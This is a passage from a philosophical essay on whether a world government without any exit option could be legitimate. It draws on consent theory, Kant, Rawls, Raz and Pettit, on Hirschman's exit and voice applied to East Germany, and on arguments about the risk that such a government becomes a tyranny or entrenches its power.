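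In the example, the government would then have authority over the 85. It could tax them, and they would have a duty to obey its lawful commands. It would have no such authority over the 15, though it could still act against them in some cases. Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, describes the model that Otsuka takes from Locke, in which individuals first hold the right to punish and then transfer it to the government. If each of the 85 had a right to stop and punish thieves, the government may do so on their behalf, even when the thief is one of the 15. That right would not allow it to make the 15 pay for a space programme or serve in its army.

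An ordinary state might tolerate 15 unwilling residents in every 100, and could try to help them move. A world government could not help them leave, and if it ruled six billion adults, 15 per cent would be 900 million people. Even if Puryear's guess about the United States held for the whole world, the figure could be close to 600 million.

Suppose that 15 of 100 residents would leave if they could, and the other 85 would choose to stay. When nobody can leave, all 100 stay, so nobody can tell from their behaviour which of them would have left. The government could send out a questionnaire, but some of the 15 would lie if they were afraid of it, and some of the 85 would never have thought about whether they wanted to leave.

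The answers would also depend on what people imagined was behind the door. Perhaps 85 would stay if it led to a struggling colony on Mars, but only 60 if it led to a prosperous country where people spoke their language. Locke's man clearly preferred staying in his room to going out into the ordinary world. When there is nothing outside, the number who "would stay" is not definite until somebody describes an alternative.

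Protest would not identify the 15 either, if Simmons is right about consent. An old objection to the residence theory is that spies and revolutionaries live in states they are trying to overthrow, and it seems ludicrous to say that they consent. Simmons answers that consent is an act rather than an attitude, so a person may well have consented to a government he detests. This reply helps the residence theory when people can leave, because the revolutionary could have gone elsewhere. If nobody could leave, the 15 would have no way to refuse, because their objections would not count.

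Puryear could say that their objections do count, because people who want to leave are not staying voluntarily. But then the government's authority over each person would depend on how that person feels from day to day. Puryear says that if the man in the locked room changed his mind, his stay would stop being voluntary. Likewise, the government would lose its authority over a resident as soon as she quarrelled with her family and began to long for another country, even if she never said so or acted on it. Consent is useful because other people can rely on it, and they could not rely on consent that ended whenever someone privately changed her mind.

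### Preferences the ruler has shaped

Puryear accepts that wanting to stay does not make staying voluntary if the desire comes from extreme manipulation. If someone had brainwashed the man into enjoying the locked room, he would not be staying voluntarily, even if he insisted that he was. Puryear suggests that such manipulation bypasses or overrides a person's reason and leaves them insufficiently sensitive to relevant considerations. Victims of oppressive conditioning, for instance, might not see a regime's cruelty as a reason to flee. He thinks that pledges of allegiance, anthems and national holidays fall well short of this, so the problem arises for oppressive dictatorships but not for the United States.

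A world government could satisfy this condition and still produce much of the contentment it relied on, because it could control people's information without damaging their reasoning. A girl who learns at school that life before unification was short and violent, and who never meets a foreigner or reads a foreign newspaper, may sensibly conclude that she would not want to live differently. Olsaretti's definition deals with one kind of deception, because it depends on what people believe about their alternatives. If a government falsely persuades its subjects that the land beyond the frontier is uninhabitable, those who stay for that reason do not stay voluntarily. The definition is less helpful when someone is content because she has never heard of anything better.

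People can also become content without being deceived. They often stop wanting things they know they can't have, and someone born into a closed world may never form the wish to leave it. Some of the 85 might stay if a door opened today but would have left years ago if it had been open all their lives. It is not obvious which of these facts should matter.

Basing authority on contentment also gives rulers a poor incentive. Suppose the government wants to raise the number of willing residents from 85 to 95. It could govern better or improve its propaganda. Puryear's view would give it the same additional authority either way, as long as the propaganda didn't override people's reason.

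### Whether the world is already closed

Some people will think all this already applies today, because everyone has to live in some state. In a passage that Puryear quotes, Simmons gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone's residence is voluntary enough to bind them. On his view, a person who moves from Chile to Canada changes governments but still has to live under one.

Philip Pettit makes another version of the argument in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. He bases legitimacy on citizens' equal share in controlling the state, and thinks a permanent option to leave might secure consent in principle but is "utterly infeasible in practice". Every state has to control its borders, so people free to leave one country may be refused entry to another, and there is no stateless territory left.

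Open borders might not help either. Pettit draws a comparison with a labour market in which workers can change jobs freely but every firm dominates its workers. Likewise, if every state dominated its members, free movement would only let people choose which regime dominated them.

These arguments damage the residence theory, but they don't help to justify a world government. If nobody today consents by staying, then France and Brazil lack their residents' consent, and a world government that replaced them would lack it too. Someone who says that a world government would change nothing is conceding that staying would not be consent under it either.

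Being able to choose among governments also seems to make a difference, even if people have to live under one of them. Everyone has to eat, but a diner who picks one restaurant out of twenty still owes that restaurant for the meal. Similarly, choosing a particular government may give it a claim on the people who chose it.

In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) first proposes that anyone who rejects every political society should be able to acquire a plot of land and declare it a sovereign state of one. He then concedes that for many people no amount of land or money would make isolation nearly as good as life in society. These people would need a range of societies diverse enough to cover the political and cultural possibilities that attract people, and enough resources to move easily and to flourish where they settled. If people with those options stayed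 where they were, we could infer that they stayed because the place suited them, not out of resignation.

The present world meets these conditions for very few people, though it comes much closer for a Danish software engineer than for a Somali farmer. Bertram adds that even good exits may not be enough to make a state legitimate, since many people would deny that a theocracy with an Inquisition and a torture chamber was legitimate just because its subjects could leave. Otsuka accepts that illiberal societies could be legitimate through the free and equal consent of their members. Still, the engineer's staying in Denmark is at least some evidence of what she accepts, because she could have moved to another country.

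A world government might offer a similar choice internally, and Otsuka favours a confederation of small self-governing societies. But people who chose one of these societies, like people who move between provinces, would be consenting only to the rules of the place they chose.

Today's system of states also differs from a singleton in that nobody is in charge of it. Nobody issues orders or demands obedience on behalf of the whole system, so it does not need anyone's consent. Pettit describes it as a nearly irreversible legacy of history, and says there is no agent we could ask to end it. Even if every state dominated its members, the system as a whole would not be the product of anyone's will. A singleton, by contrast, is an agency that makes decisions. Pettit mentions a single world state as an unlikely limiting case of the present system. But his reason for saying that people need not object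 to living under a state at all is that nobody's domination brought this about. That would not be true of a world government that had conquered its rivals.

The argument from the locked room therefore shows at most that a world government has the consent of its contented subjects, and only if people can consent by staying where they have no way to refuse. Contented subjects who said yes in a secret ballot would more clearly have consented, but by voting rather than by residence. Neither kind of consent would give the government a right to rule everyone. Replying to Bertram, Otsuka allows that extreme practical necessity could make political authority legitimate without consent, just as it could be legitimate to take a kidney from an unwilling person if that were the only way to stop a disease from killing millions. Such necessity might justify governing the 15 who would leave, even though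 they had not consented.

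## Theories of legitimacy that do not depend on exit

A world government that lacks its subjects' consent might still have a right to rule them on other grounds. Philosophers have proposed that a government can have this right because people living side by side need common laws, because everyone could reasonably accept its constitution, because obeying it helps people do what they ought to do anyway, or because the people control it. None of these grounds refers to exit, but a theory of this kind can still depend on other states if one of its premises is true only while those states exist.

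### Kant and unavoidable neighbours

Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, explains that Kant's idea of Right concerns embodied persons who "live on a finite surface" and therefore cannot avoid interacting. A family that quarrelled with its neighbours could keep moving away on an endless plain, but on a globe it would eventually meet someone else.

In *The Science of Right*, Kant says people must wrong nobody, even if that means avoiding all company. If they cannot avoid company, they must enter a society that secures what belongs to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* calls this a duty to enter a "civil condition" and traces it to every rational being's innate right to freedom.

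The duty applies even to honest people. Suppose two honest farmers both claim a meadow. Neither can bind the other just by announcing a claim, and neither has any assurance that the other will respect the boundary. If they disagree about where it runs, nobody has the authority to decide. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, uses defects like these to explain why Kant thinks people need a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. In his lectures, Kant told people to give up trying to "seek right according to your own judgment". A farmer who refuses insists on judging his own case, so his neighbours may compel him to join them without his consent. He cannot complain that there is no empty land to move to, because his duty arises from that lack of land.

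Kant's theory therefore suits a closed world well. It even seems to support a world government, since France and Germany cannot avoid each other any more than the farmers can. But Kant feared that a world state would be despotic.

In *Institutional Legitimacy*, Adams summarises Simmons's objection to theories of this kind. There may be strong reasons to prefer a state to anarchy, but they do not show that a particular state has the right to direct and coerce a particular person. For example, the fact that Canada is better than anarchy does not explain why a Canadian owes anything to Canada rather than to Norway. The objection still applies when the world has only one government and no other state exists, because a different world government could always replace the existing one, and the need for common laws does not settle which of them should rule.

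Kant's own view of resistance would also be much harsher in a closed world. Pettit points out that Kant allowed the subjects of even a tyrannical government only the "freedom of the pen", meaning they could try to persuade the ruler but not call for a change of regime. Kant also recognised a right to emigrate, on the ground that a state does not own its subjects, so people who failed to persuade their ruler could at least leave. Under a singleton they could not. Ripstein defends a more generous reading, on which some regimes are too bad to count as a civil condition. On the harsher reading, Kant's theory places no further requirements on a government when its subjects can no longer leave.

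### Rawls and the right to emigrate

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that a right to emigrate does not make people's acceptance of their government free. He contrasted leaving a country with leaving a church. A Catholic who loses her faith can stop going to Mass, and because the state protects her liberty of conscience, the church has authority over her only as long as she accepts it. Her country's language, culture and history, however, have shaped her since before she could choose anything. Rawls therefore treated political society as closed, assuming that people enter it by birth and leave it by death.

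This assumption simplifies the situation of a Belgian, who can move to France. It would describe a subject of a world government almost exactly.

Rawls held that power people have not freely accepted needs another kind of justification. He was concerned more with force than with duties of obedience, and Adams quotes his phrase that political power "is always coercive power". In his view, citizens may use this power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal persons, can reasonably be expected to endorse. A constitution that made one church's scripture the supreme law would fail this test, because a Buddhist could not reasonably be expected to endorse it.

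A world government would face the same test as Belgium but find it much harder to pass. Rawls drew his idea of free and equal citizens from the public culture of democratic societies. A world constitution would also have to be justifiable to people who grew up without that culture and may reject it. The government could limit itself to a few principles that nearly everyone shares, or call the dissenters unreasonable and go ahead without their agreement. At present, some people who cannot accept a liberal constitution can live in a country that does not have one. If a world government dismissed them as unreasonable, it would be ruling them on terms they reject, and they would have no other country to move to.

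It also matters who decides what people can reasonably be expected to accept. In *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, Levitov (2010) objects that both defenders and critics of public justification often treat it as philosophical reasoning about a hypothetical question, with people's actual beliefs playing only a secondary part. He thinks it should be a practice carried out in public. The ruler of a singleton could easily commission a treatise arguing that everyone has reason to accept the constitution, but justifying it in public would require a free press and people who dare to disagree.

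### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives an instrumental account of authority as a service to the people under it. He argues that a government has authority over someone if she would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying its directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a driver already has reason not to hit anyone, and she will usually do better by obeying traffic lights than by guessing what other drivers intend.

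A government's authority can vary by person and subject. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the government does. Adams says such authority is too piecemeal to support a general duty to obey the law.

Raz's test makes no reference to other governments, so a singleton could pass it. If the singleton were a machine that understood medicine and economics better than any human being, it might have authority on more subjects than any government has ever had. Raz later added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a husband or wife is a plausible example. This would limit a singleton's authority, as it limits every government's. Other countries provide evidence about whether a government passes Raz's test. A Dane who doubts her government's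 drug policy, for example, can look at how Portugal's has worked. But a government could have authority even if there were no others to compare it with.

Adams proposes a weaker idea of legitimacy as a right to function without coercive interference. An institution forfeits this right by violating other people's rights seriously enough. The Ku Klux Klan has forfeited it, while a golf club with racist membership rules has not, although people may denounce the club and protest against it. Institutions that coerce people face a stricter standard. They must at least be necessary for some goal that morality requires. If an institution is the only one that can achieve such a goal, Adams gives it more leeway to do wrong before it loses its legitimacy.

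This leeway could be dangerous in a closed world. A singleton would be the only institution able to keep the peace, but perhaps because it had stopped everyone else from doing so. If a government made itself indispensable by eliminating the alternatives, it would be odd to excuse its wrongs because it is indispensable.

Adams also thinks that every legitimate state already has the voluntary compliance of most of its citizens. A state without it would have to use force on a huge scale, which would endanger people's rights and probably fail. A singleton with good enough surveillance and automated police might succeed in ruling by force, but it would still endanger people's rights and so be illegitimate on Adams's account.

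### Pettit's control theory

Democratic theories require that people subject to power have a say in how it is used. Abizadeh, in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, applies this even to borders, arguing that foreigners a state keeps out should have a right to help decide its border policy. A world government would have no foreigners and could satisfy the principle by giving everyone a vote, though one vote among billions might have very little influence.

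Pettit has a demanding account of what giving people a say must achieve. He belongs to a republican tradition that understands freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. The seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney held that even someone who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is a slave.

On this view, governing well is not enough to make a state legitimate. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the American colonists complained, but in the Declaratory Act it asserted full power to make laws binding them. The colonists were rid of the tax, but they were angry that Parliament still claimed it could impose another whenever it liked.

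Choosing virtuous rulers does not solve the problem either. The political theorist Daniel Bell has defended an idealised version of China's system that would select officials for expertise and impartiality. Pettit agrees that a virtuous ruler is more reliable than one who is kind only to be remembered well. But virtuous people can become corrupt or give in to temptation, and unchecked power makes both more likely. The subjects would still depend on the ruler's will staying good.

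Consent on entry also does not protect people from what happens afterwards. A foreigner might agree to become someone's slave in order to live in ancient Rome, but he would still be a slave. A state could avoid this problem by requiring unanimous agreement to every law, but no real state could function that way. Pettit rejects consent through exit as equally impractical in a world of closed borders.

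Rousseau proposed that citizens rule themselves through a general will, which they would find by majority vote. Pettit objects that the outvoted minority do not share that will, so the state still dominates them. The majority's views may also be inconsistent. Suppose Ann thinks a factory polluted the river but the pollution harmed nobody. Ben thinks the factory polluted the river and the pollution made people ill. Carla thinks the pollution made people ill but came from somewhere else. A majority believes the factory polluted the river, and a majority believes the pollution made people ill, but a majority also denies that the factory made anyone ill.

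Pettit's own theory starts from an everyday arrangement in which you give a friend your passport because you keep spending too much on impulsive weekend trips. You tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and he refuses. He interferes with you but does not dominate you, because he is acting on your terms.

Nobody sets the terms for a state in this way. People are born under it and share it with millions of others who also want to constrain it. Pettit thinks the most a person can fairly ask for is an equal share in controlling the state. This requires a system of influence that gives everyone equal access and imposes constraints that anyone willing to live on equal terms with others can accept.

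To show why the constraints have to be enforceable, Pettit imagines a ruling committee that decides everything by considerations that all citizens recognise as relevant, such as fairness, privacy and efficiency. Its decisions might be excellent, but it would still dominate the citizens, because nothing forces it to decide this way. It stops dominating them only as they become able to make it hard for the committee to decide on other grounds. For this, Pettit suggests competitive elections, limits on the influence of the rich, independent auditors, courts that hear challenges, street protests, and a constitution that nobody can amend too quickly.

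Pettit uses a "tough luck" test to decide whether such controls are strong enough. Suppose a zoning decision lowers the value of your house. If the authorities made it under effective and equally shared control, you can see it as you would storm damage, which is unwelcome but nothing to resent. If they could have done whatever they pleased, resentment is appropriate. Few existing states would pass completely, and he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

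### When the state could let people go

Even a well-controlled state rules people who never asked to have a state at all. Pettit argues that it does not dominate them just by continuing to exist, because it has no real choice about that. He makes the point briefly, in a footnote that cites Olsaretti's work on voluntary choice. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state imposes its will on people by continuing to rule them only if it continues voluntarily.
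2. It continues voluntarily only if it has an acceptable alternative.
3. The alternative is to give up its power.
4. If it gave up its power, other states would take over its population and territory.
5. That would be unacceptable.
6. So the state does not impose its will on people merely by continuing to rule them.

Step 4 is false for a singleton, which has no rivals. If it released a province, no foreign army could invade, and it could use its own forces to stop neighbouring provinces from attacking. It would lose some taxes and perhaps some pride, but those losses may be acceptable. In that case the singleton rules the province voluntarily, and by Pettit's own standard its continued rule is an imposition of will. This holds even if the singleton inherited its position and never conquered anyone.

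Pettit thinks that states cannot give up power because they fear being taken over. Merging all states into one would remove that fear, so this reason would no longer apply. Pettit does not draw this inference from his premises, and he thinks that even such a merger would preserve the present system.

Step 4 is already doubtful for parts of existing states. No third country seized Norway when Sweden let it go. The argument shows at most that a state cannot safely abolish itself, so a state might still be able to release a region.

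A singleton could answer that an independent province might build weapons that threatened everyone else. If that risk were serious, independence might be unacceptable even without a rival state waiting to move in. But the risk would justify only as much control as it takes to prevent the weapons. It might justify inspecting the province's laboratories, for example, but not running its schools.

Pettit's best reply is probably that people would end up under some coercive order anyway. In *The State*, Pettit (2023) argues that something like a state would very likely emerge among people under the conditions that have prevailed since the agricultural revolution. They would develop conventions and norms, then laws, and then authorities to interpret the laws and punish offenders. Those authorities would make the laws coercive so that they worked, and territorial so that offenders could not escape.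 So if a singleton withdrew from a province, the inhabitants would soon have another government, and they could hardly blame the singleton for the fact that somebody was coercing them.

This reply implies that some coercion is unavoidable, but not that coercion by the singleton is. The inhabitants might much prefer a government of their own. The argument also assumes rough equality among at least the most privileged people, so that no individual or clique can take over. Pettit illustrates this with the English barons, who could make King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 because nobody among them could rule by sheer force. A singleton can rule by sheer force, so its subjects could not make it accept terms as the barons did.

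*Domination and enforcement* challenges a bolder version of the reply, which holds that freedom by its nature requires a state. In an ideal stateless society, people would be safe from one another only because everyone chose to behave well. Pettit's republican would call that domination. But a state can control potential dominators only if the people who run it choose to go along, so people's safety would still depend on the choices of others. The paper concludes that freedom requires a state, if at all, only because of facts such as scarcity and human weakness. If so, how much coercion is unavoidable depends on circumstances, and a singleton with enormous wealth and power could change many of them.

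Another objection is that Pettit lets necessity excuse too much. He says that states must control their borders to remain states, so he does not count closed borders against their legitimacy. A critic replied in 2014 that any policy a state needed for its survival would then have the same excuse. Suppose a state could survive only by enslaving some of its people, chose the slaves by lottery, and let them leave, but no other country would admit them. It seems absurd to call this tough luck. Pettit does require that necessary policies not be discriminatory and dominating, but the dispute is about whether a closed border is dominating. The critic added that consent theorists could use the same excuse by saying that a state needs consent only for what it is not compelled to do.

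If necessity excuses some policies, it excuses fewer as a government becomes more secure. A singleton can seldom truthfully claim, as Belgium plausibly can, that certain actions would cause its collapse.

### What a government without an outside would owe

Under Kant's and Raz's theories, the requirements for legitimacy are no stricter for a singleton than for an ordinary state such as Belgium. Under Rawls's theory, a singleton must offer the same justification as an ordinary state, but to everyone on Earth. Pettit's theory sets stricter requirements for a singleton, because people must share control of its decisions, including the decision to go on ruling a province. They would need a way to contest whether the common government should rule them at all, as well as what laws it makes.

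Voice would also have to be stronger, since no rival states or departing taxpayers would help restrain the government. A singleton could have internal checks even though Bostrom defines it as having a single agency at the top. Pettit argues that a sovereign can be made up of several bodies that check one another, much as the University of Oxford is made up of its colleges. In his simplest example, one committee proposes laws and another decides whether to enact them, and neither is the ultimate decider. A world government could have this structure and still act as one agent towards any challenger.

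Contestation could need more protection under a singleton than it does now. On Pettit's view, citizens of a legitimate state do not have to obey every law, but they may contest laws only within the system. He adds that every system leaves them at least civil disobedience, which means breaking a law publicly and accepting the punishment. A singleton with advanced surveillance may not leave them even that, because if it could prevent every offence, nobody could break a law in protest. Such a government might have to deliberately leave people able to disobey.

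People would also need to be able to reverse a world government's decisions. A bad world constitution would bind everyone, including generations who had no part in writing it. Pettit says that under rule by a robot, later generations would be subject to the will of those who introduced it unless they could reconsider the arrangement, and the same is true of a world constitution. He also wants constitutions to be hard to amend quickly, so the founders of a world constitution would have to protect minorities from sudden changes without making their own mistakes permanent.

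In the earlier example, 15 of every 100 residents would leave if they could. If there really were nowhere for them to go, and the government could do nothing about it, they might regard this as tough luck. If the government could give them an island but refused, they would have grounds for resentment unless they had both had an equal chance to argue for the island and been refused for reasons they too could recognise as relevant. A risk that they would build weapons there might be such a reason, but the government's wish to keep its territory intact would not be.

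## Exit as a refuge and as a check on rulers

A right to contest a government's decisions does little for someone the police are about to arrest, who needs somewhere to flee. Gibbon thought the Europe of his day was much safer than the Roman Empire because it had many rulers. The example of other kings and fear of his enemies would restrain a tyrant somewhat, and anyone he persecuted could find refuge in a neighbouring country and be free to complain about him there. Rome had no such neighbours, so the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies.

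Gibbon was describing several benefits of neighbouring countries. They give fugitives a refuge and make rulers compete for taxpayers. They can also set an example, because people who see how well their neighbours live may demand the same without moving. These benefits depend on different features of the outside world, so a world government might be able to replace some of them and not others.

### Refuge

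Hirschman left Germany as a young man after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes his later recollection that most young Jews emigrated and left a severely weakened community behind. Hirschman wrote that there was no practical possibility of effective voice "regardless of whether one left or stayed". He suspected that repressed guilt about this was the true origin of his book on exit and voice.

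The emigrants did not improve the German government by leaving, but they had every reason to go. Many people in their position never find a country that will let them in. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Germany, and hardly any of those countries offered to admit more.

A world of many states still gives people some protection against persecution. If one country refuses a refugee, they can try another, and a persecutor who wanted to close every border would have to persuade or conquer every other government.

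### Competition for residents and capital

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how towns could compete for residents much as shops compete for customers. One town has high taxes and good schools, while another has low taxes and few services, and families move to the one that suits them. A town that taxes heavily and spends the money badly loses people. The model relies on strong assumptions: there are many towns, residents know the differences between them, jobs don't tie anyone to a place, and no town's policies affect another. All the towns can be under one national government, so the model does not require a foreign country.

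The legal scholar Ilya Somin applies the idea to whole countries in a Cato Institute essay against world government. He thinks "foot voting" is in some ways better than voting in elections. A single voter almost never changes the result, so it is rational for her to know little about politics, but a family choosing between two countries will usually get the one it chooses, so it has a strong reason to learn about both.

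Competition gives the most protection to people whose departure would hurt a government. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa discusses the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its money abroad. Workers could not move abroad so easily to avoid taxes on their wages. Some departures even benefit a government. A government funded by oil revenue loses little when a critical journalist emigrates, and it then faces less criticism.

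### When leaving helps the people who stay

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that an organisation can do well by responding to either departures or complaints. A firm with many competitors watches its sales. A monopoly's customers cannot leave, so it may have to set up a way to hear their complaints. He worried more about organisations in between, such as a public school in a town with a few private ones. The parents who care most about education move their children, and the public school loses the people who would have complained loudest. Its officials may even welcome having fewer complaints. Loyalty can delay this, because loyal members stay and complain for a while even when they could leave.

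A complaint can carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as costly, and voice as members' ability to get a share of what is saved when they stay. Suppose that moving abroad would cost an engineer the equivalent of 30 days' pay. Her government can tax her up to 30 days' pay more than the foreign one would without driving her away. It takes all 30 if she has no say in policy, but she might get the extra tax down to 15 if she can bargain. If there is nowhere else to go, her staying saves nothing, and on this reasoning the government has no need to bargain with her.

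Schoppa objects that such models leave out how people come to organise. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, everyone still needs water and nobody can escape the increase alone, so even people who rarely protest have a reason to act together. People who stay in one place for years also form friendships and associations that make protest easier. Schoppa concludes that citizens can have power when exit is easy or very difficult, but have less when it is moderately difficult.

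This gives some hope for a world without external exit, but the hope depends on protests being able to bring a ruler down. A dictator who raises the price of water has to worry about that, but a singleton that could put down any protest would not.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of East Germany's history, exit seemed to weaken voice, as Hirschman's theory predicted. The government still let some people leave after it built the Wall. Its files on emigration applications show that active opponents were more likely than others to get permission, though officials also punished people for applying. This policy removed critics, but it also gave discontented people a reason to cause trouble, since that might get them out.

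In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, who began crossing it to reach West Germany. Protest at home grew, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Hirschman (1993) concluded in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that flight and protest together brought down the regime. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at Leipzig, with pointing out that this contradicted his model to the extent that it treated leaving and protesting as competing responses.

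The protesters were divided about leaving. Some chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman in interviews in 1992 that the second slogan could mean either that they were staying although they didn't like it or that the government would not get rid of them.

People can also use protest as a means of leaving. Hirschman cites Rebecca Scott's research on Cuba, where an 1880 statute imposed certain duties of treatment and payment on slave owners. A substantial number of slaves, allied with abolitionists, won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke these rules. Scott calls this "voice in pursuit of exit".

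In a 2003 comparison of East German counties, the sociologist Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found that protest was greater in counties with more emigration, up to a point, but smaller where emigration was heaviest. They argued that departures at first show people how many of their neighbours are discontented, but eventually break up the groups of friends and colleagues who would have protested together. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) developed a theory of how exit affects collective action.

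The rising part of this curve is the weaker evidence, because a county with many discontented people would have had more emigrants and more protesters even if emigration had no effect on protest. Discontent alone would not explain why protest fell where emigration was heaviest. The study therefore gives some support to both of Hirschman's accounts, with the one that applies depending on how many people leave.

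A world government would not face quite the same kind of exodus as East Germany. The refugees had a rich democracy that would take them in, and they reached it because another country stopped guarding its border. Emigration was also unusually threatening to East Germany. Poland would have remained the Polish state even if many Poles had left, but a second German state had little reason to exist once its people could move to the larger and richer one.

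### Comparison with other societies

Somin argues that communism fell in Eastern Europe partly because people there could see how the West lived. He thinks Spain and Portugal, which became democracies in the 1970s, probably helped inspire the later spread of democracy in Latin America. Such influence is hard to isolate, since Latin America also had a severe debt crisis as democracy spread there.

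Research on migrants gives somewhat firmer evidence. In 2009 the economist Antonio Spilimbergo found that countries that sent students to democracies tended to become more democratic, but those that sent them to undemocratic countries did not. A 2017 study of Moldova by Toman Barsbai and colleagues found that the governing Communist Party did worse in communities that had sent many emigrants to western Europe, but not in those that had sent them to Russia. Communities that already leaned towards the West may have sent more people there, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

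In both studies the destination mattered, which suggests that people learned from living in a differently governed country and brought or wrote home what they had learned. They would learn much less by moving between two provinces with the same constitution and schoolbooks.

### The case that a world state would become a tyranny

Kant's "soulless despotism" is probably the best-known warning against a world state, but scholars disagree about what he meant. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating such a state by force, which fits his description of "one power overgrowing the rest". Ripstein reads the remark as a rejection of colonialism. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that a violent origin cannot be what makes a world state despotic, because Kant thought that states usually began in violence and that even a despotic monarchy could reform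 itself gradually.

In another essay, Kant says that universal peace could endanger freedom by leading to "the most fearful despotism", and that this had happened more than once with states that grew too large. This supports Fang, because Kant blames size there and does not mention conquest.

Fang gives two reasons why size would matter to Kant. Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, and people take less interest in distant decisions whose effects on their lives they can hardly trace. He also relied on rivalry between states. He wrote that the danger of war was "the sole thing that moderates despotism", because a ruler needs wealth to be strong and people do not produce wealth without freedom. On this view, a king of Prussia who interferes with his merchants will fall behind France, even if none of them emigrate.

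A world state would have no rival to fear. Still, rivalry does not always favour freedom, since governments that expect a war also conscript people and censor newspapers.

Somin lists three dangers of a world government, each less likely but more serious than the one before. It would stifle diversity and competition between states, it would leave dissatisfied people nowhere to emigrate to, and it might become a dictatorship or even a totalitarian state. Like Bostrom, he points out that a bad world regime would have no rivals that could overthrow it or whose example could make its subjects discontented. He guesses that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two of its founding is far below 50 per cent, but thinks the consequences would be so bad that even a small risk matters.

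To show how small risks accumulate, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The risk over a century is about 63 per cent. He gives it as 37 per cent, which is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99 to the power 100).

If a world democracy had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a world dictatorship had the same chance of becoming a democracy, people would live under each kind of government about half the time in the long run. The outlook is much worse if dictators get better at holding on to power.

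MacAskill calls one way this could happen "lock-in escape velocity". Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* gives the example of a world government whose leaders can at first make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years, but no longer. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 years to secure another 40. They don't need a grand plan at the start, and the point of no return may come long before anyone knows how to hold power indefinitely.

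Suppose each step has a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing ten steps is then about 35 per cent. Ten steps of 10 years each would take a century, but if the first takes 10 years and each later step takes twice as long as the one before, all ten take 10,230 years.

In an ordinary country, a ruler can use his first ten years to disarm his opponents at home, but he can seldom disarm foreign rivals and exiles, who could still stop him. The leaders of a world government would face only internal opponents.

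MacAskill also describes a hopeful version in which delegates from every country meet for a month, adopt a constitution that lasts only a year, and then renegotiate it, giving themselves more time whenever they need it. Short terms could give people time to correct mistakes, provided those in office do not use each term to lengthen the next.

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the same danger in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He was particularly worried about technology that could extend rulers' lives or help them screen successors for loyalty, since totalitarian regimes have often softened after a leader died. His estimate was a personal guess and is now old, but his reasoning about succession does not depend on it.

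### What defenders of a world state reply

Defenders of a world state usually propose a limited one. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Luis Cabrera have both argued for a democratic world government. In *The Universal Republic* (2024), the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi defends a federal version in which national and smaller governments would make most decisions. The constitution would reserve some powers for them that the centre could not claim unilaterally.

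Kant called a government despotic when the ruler carries out laws that he has made himself, and republican when different people make and execute the laws. A world state with separate branches would not be despotic in this sense, which gives its defenders some help. Fang answers that separation is only a formal requirement, because a legislature can still pass laws that serve private interests. He also notes that Kant's theory of sovereignty leaves local governments no authority to resist the centre. A modern federation can leave out that part of Kant's theory, as most do.

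Somin doubts that federal limits on a world government would last. Central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, often in response to crises. These cases show how a world government might come to do more than its founders intended, but they don't show that it would become a tyranny, since all three countries remained democracies with working state or provincial governments.

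Koenig-Archibugi tested statistically whether the fear of tyranny is justified. He applied lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction, to 120 years of data on most of the world's countries. It selected the geographical, economic, cultural and social features that best predicted whether a democracy survived. He then entered the values for the whole world as if it were one country, including its inequality and its many languages and religions. *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, his summary of the work for Democracy Without Borders, reports that a democratic world state would be about as likely to survive as the average country that has been democratic at some point since 1900.

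This is good evidence against the claim that the world is too diverse or too unequal for democracy. It is much weaker evidence about a world with only one polity, because every country in the data had foreign neighbours. Some of those neighbours sheltered its dissidents or set an example for its citizens, and others threatened it. No statistical method could be used to find out from these countries how democracy fares without neighbours.

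Even if the estimate is right, failure would matter more in a single world democracy, because its people would have no other democracy to flee to. If 100 separate democracies each had the same chance of failing as the world democracy, say 1 per cent a year, one would fail in an average year, and its people could flee to the other 99.

Koenig-Archibugi defends a state that existing countries form by agreement. He rules out conquest because nine nuclear-armed powers and 27 million active-duty military and paramilitary personnel could resist it. His results are therefore weak evidence about a government that took power through the sudden technological lead MacAskill and Hadshar describe, since such a government might never have been democratic.

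Another reply is that exit today mostly serves the rich. The Wallenbergs' freedom to move their money mainly restrained Swedish governments from taxing the Wallenbergs. Somin objects to the plan for a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms because it would suppress competition between countries, and he fears that a world government could impose something more onerous. Someone who thinks that countries tax such firms too little would see that power as an advantage of world government. Somin and such a person disagree about how much tax is excessive, and the mobility of capital does not settle that question.

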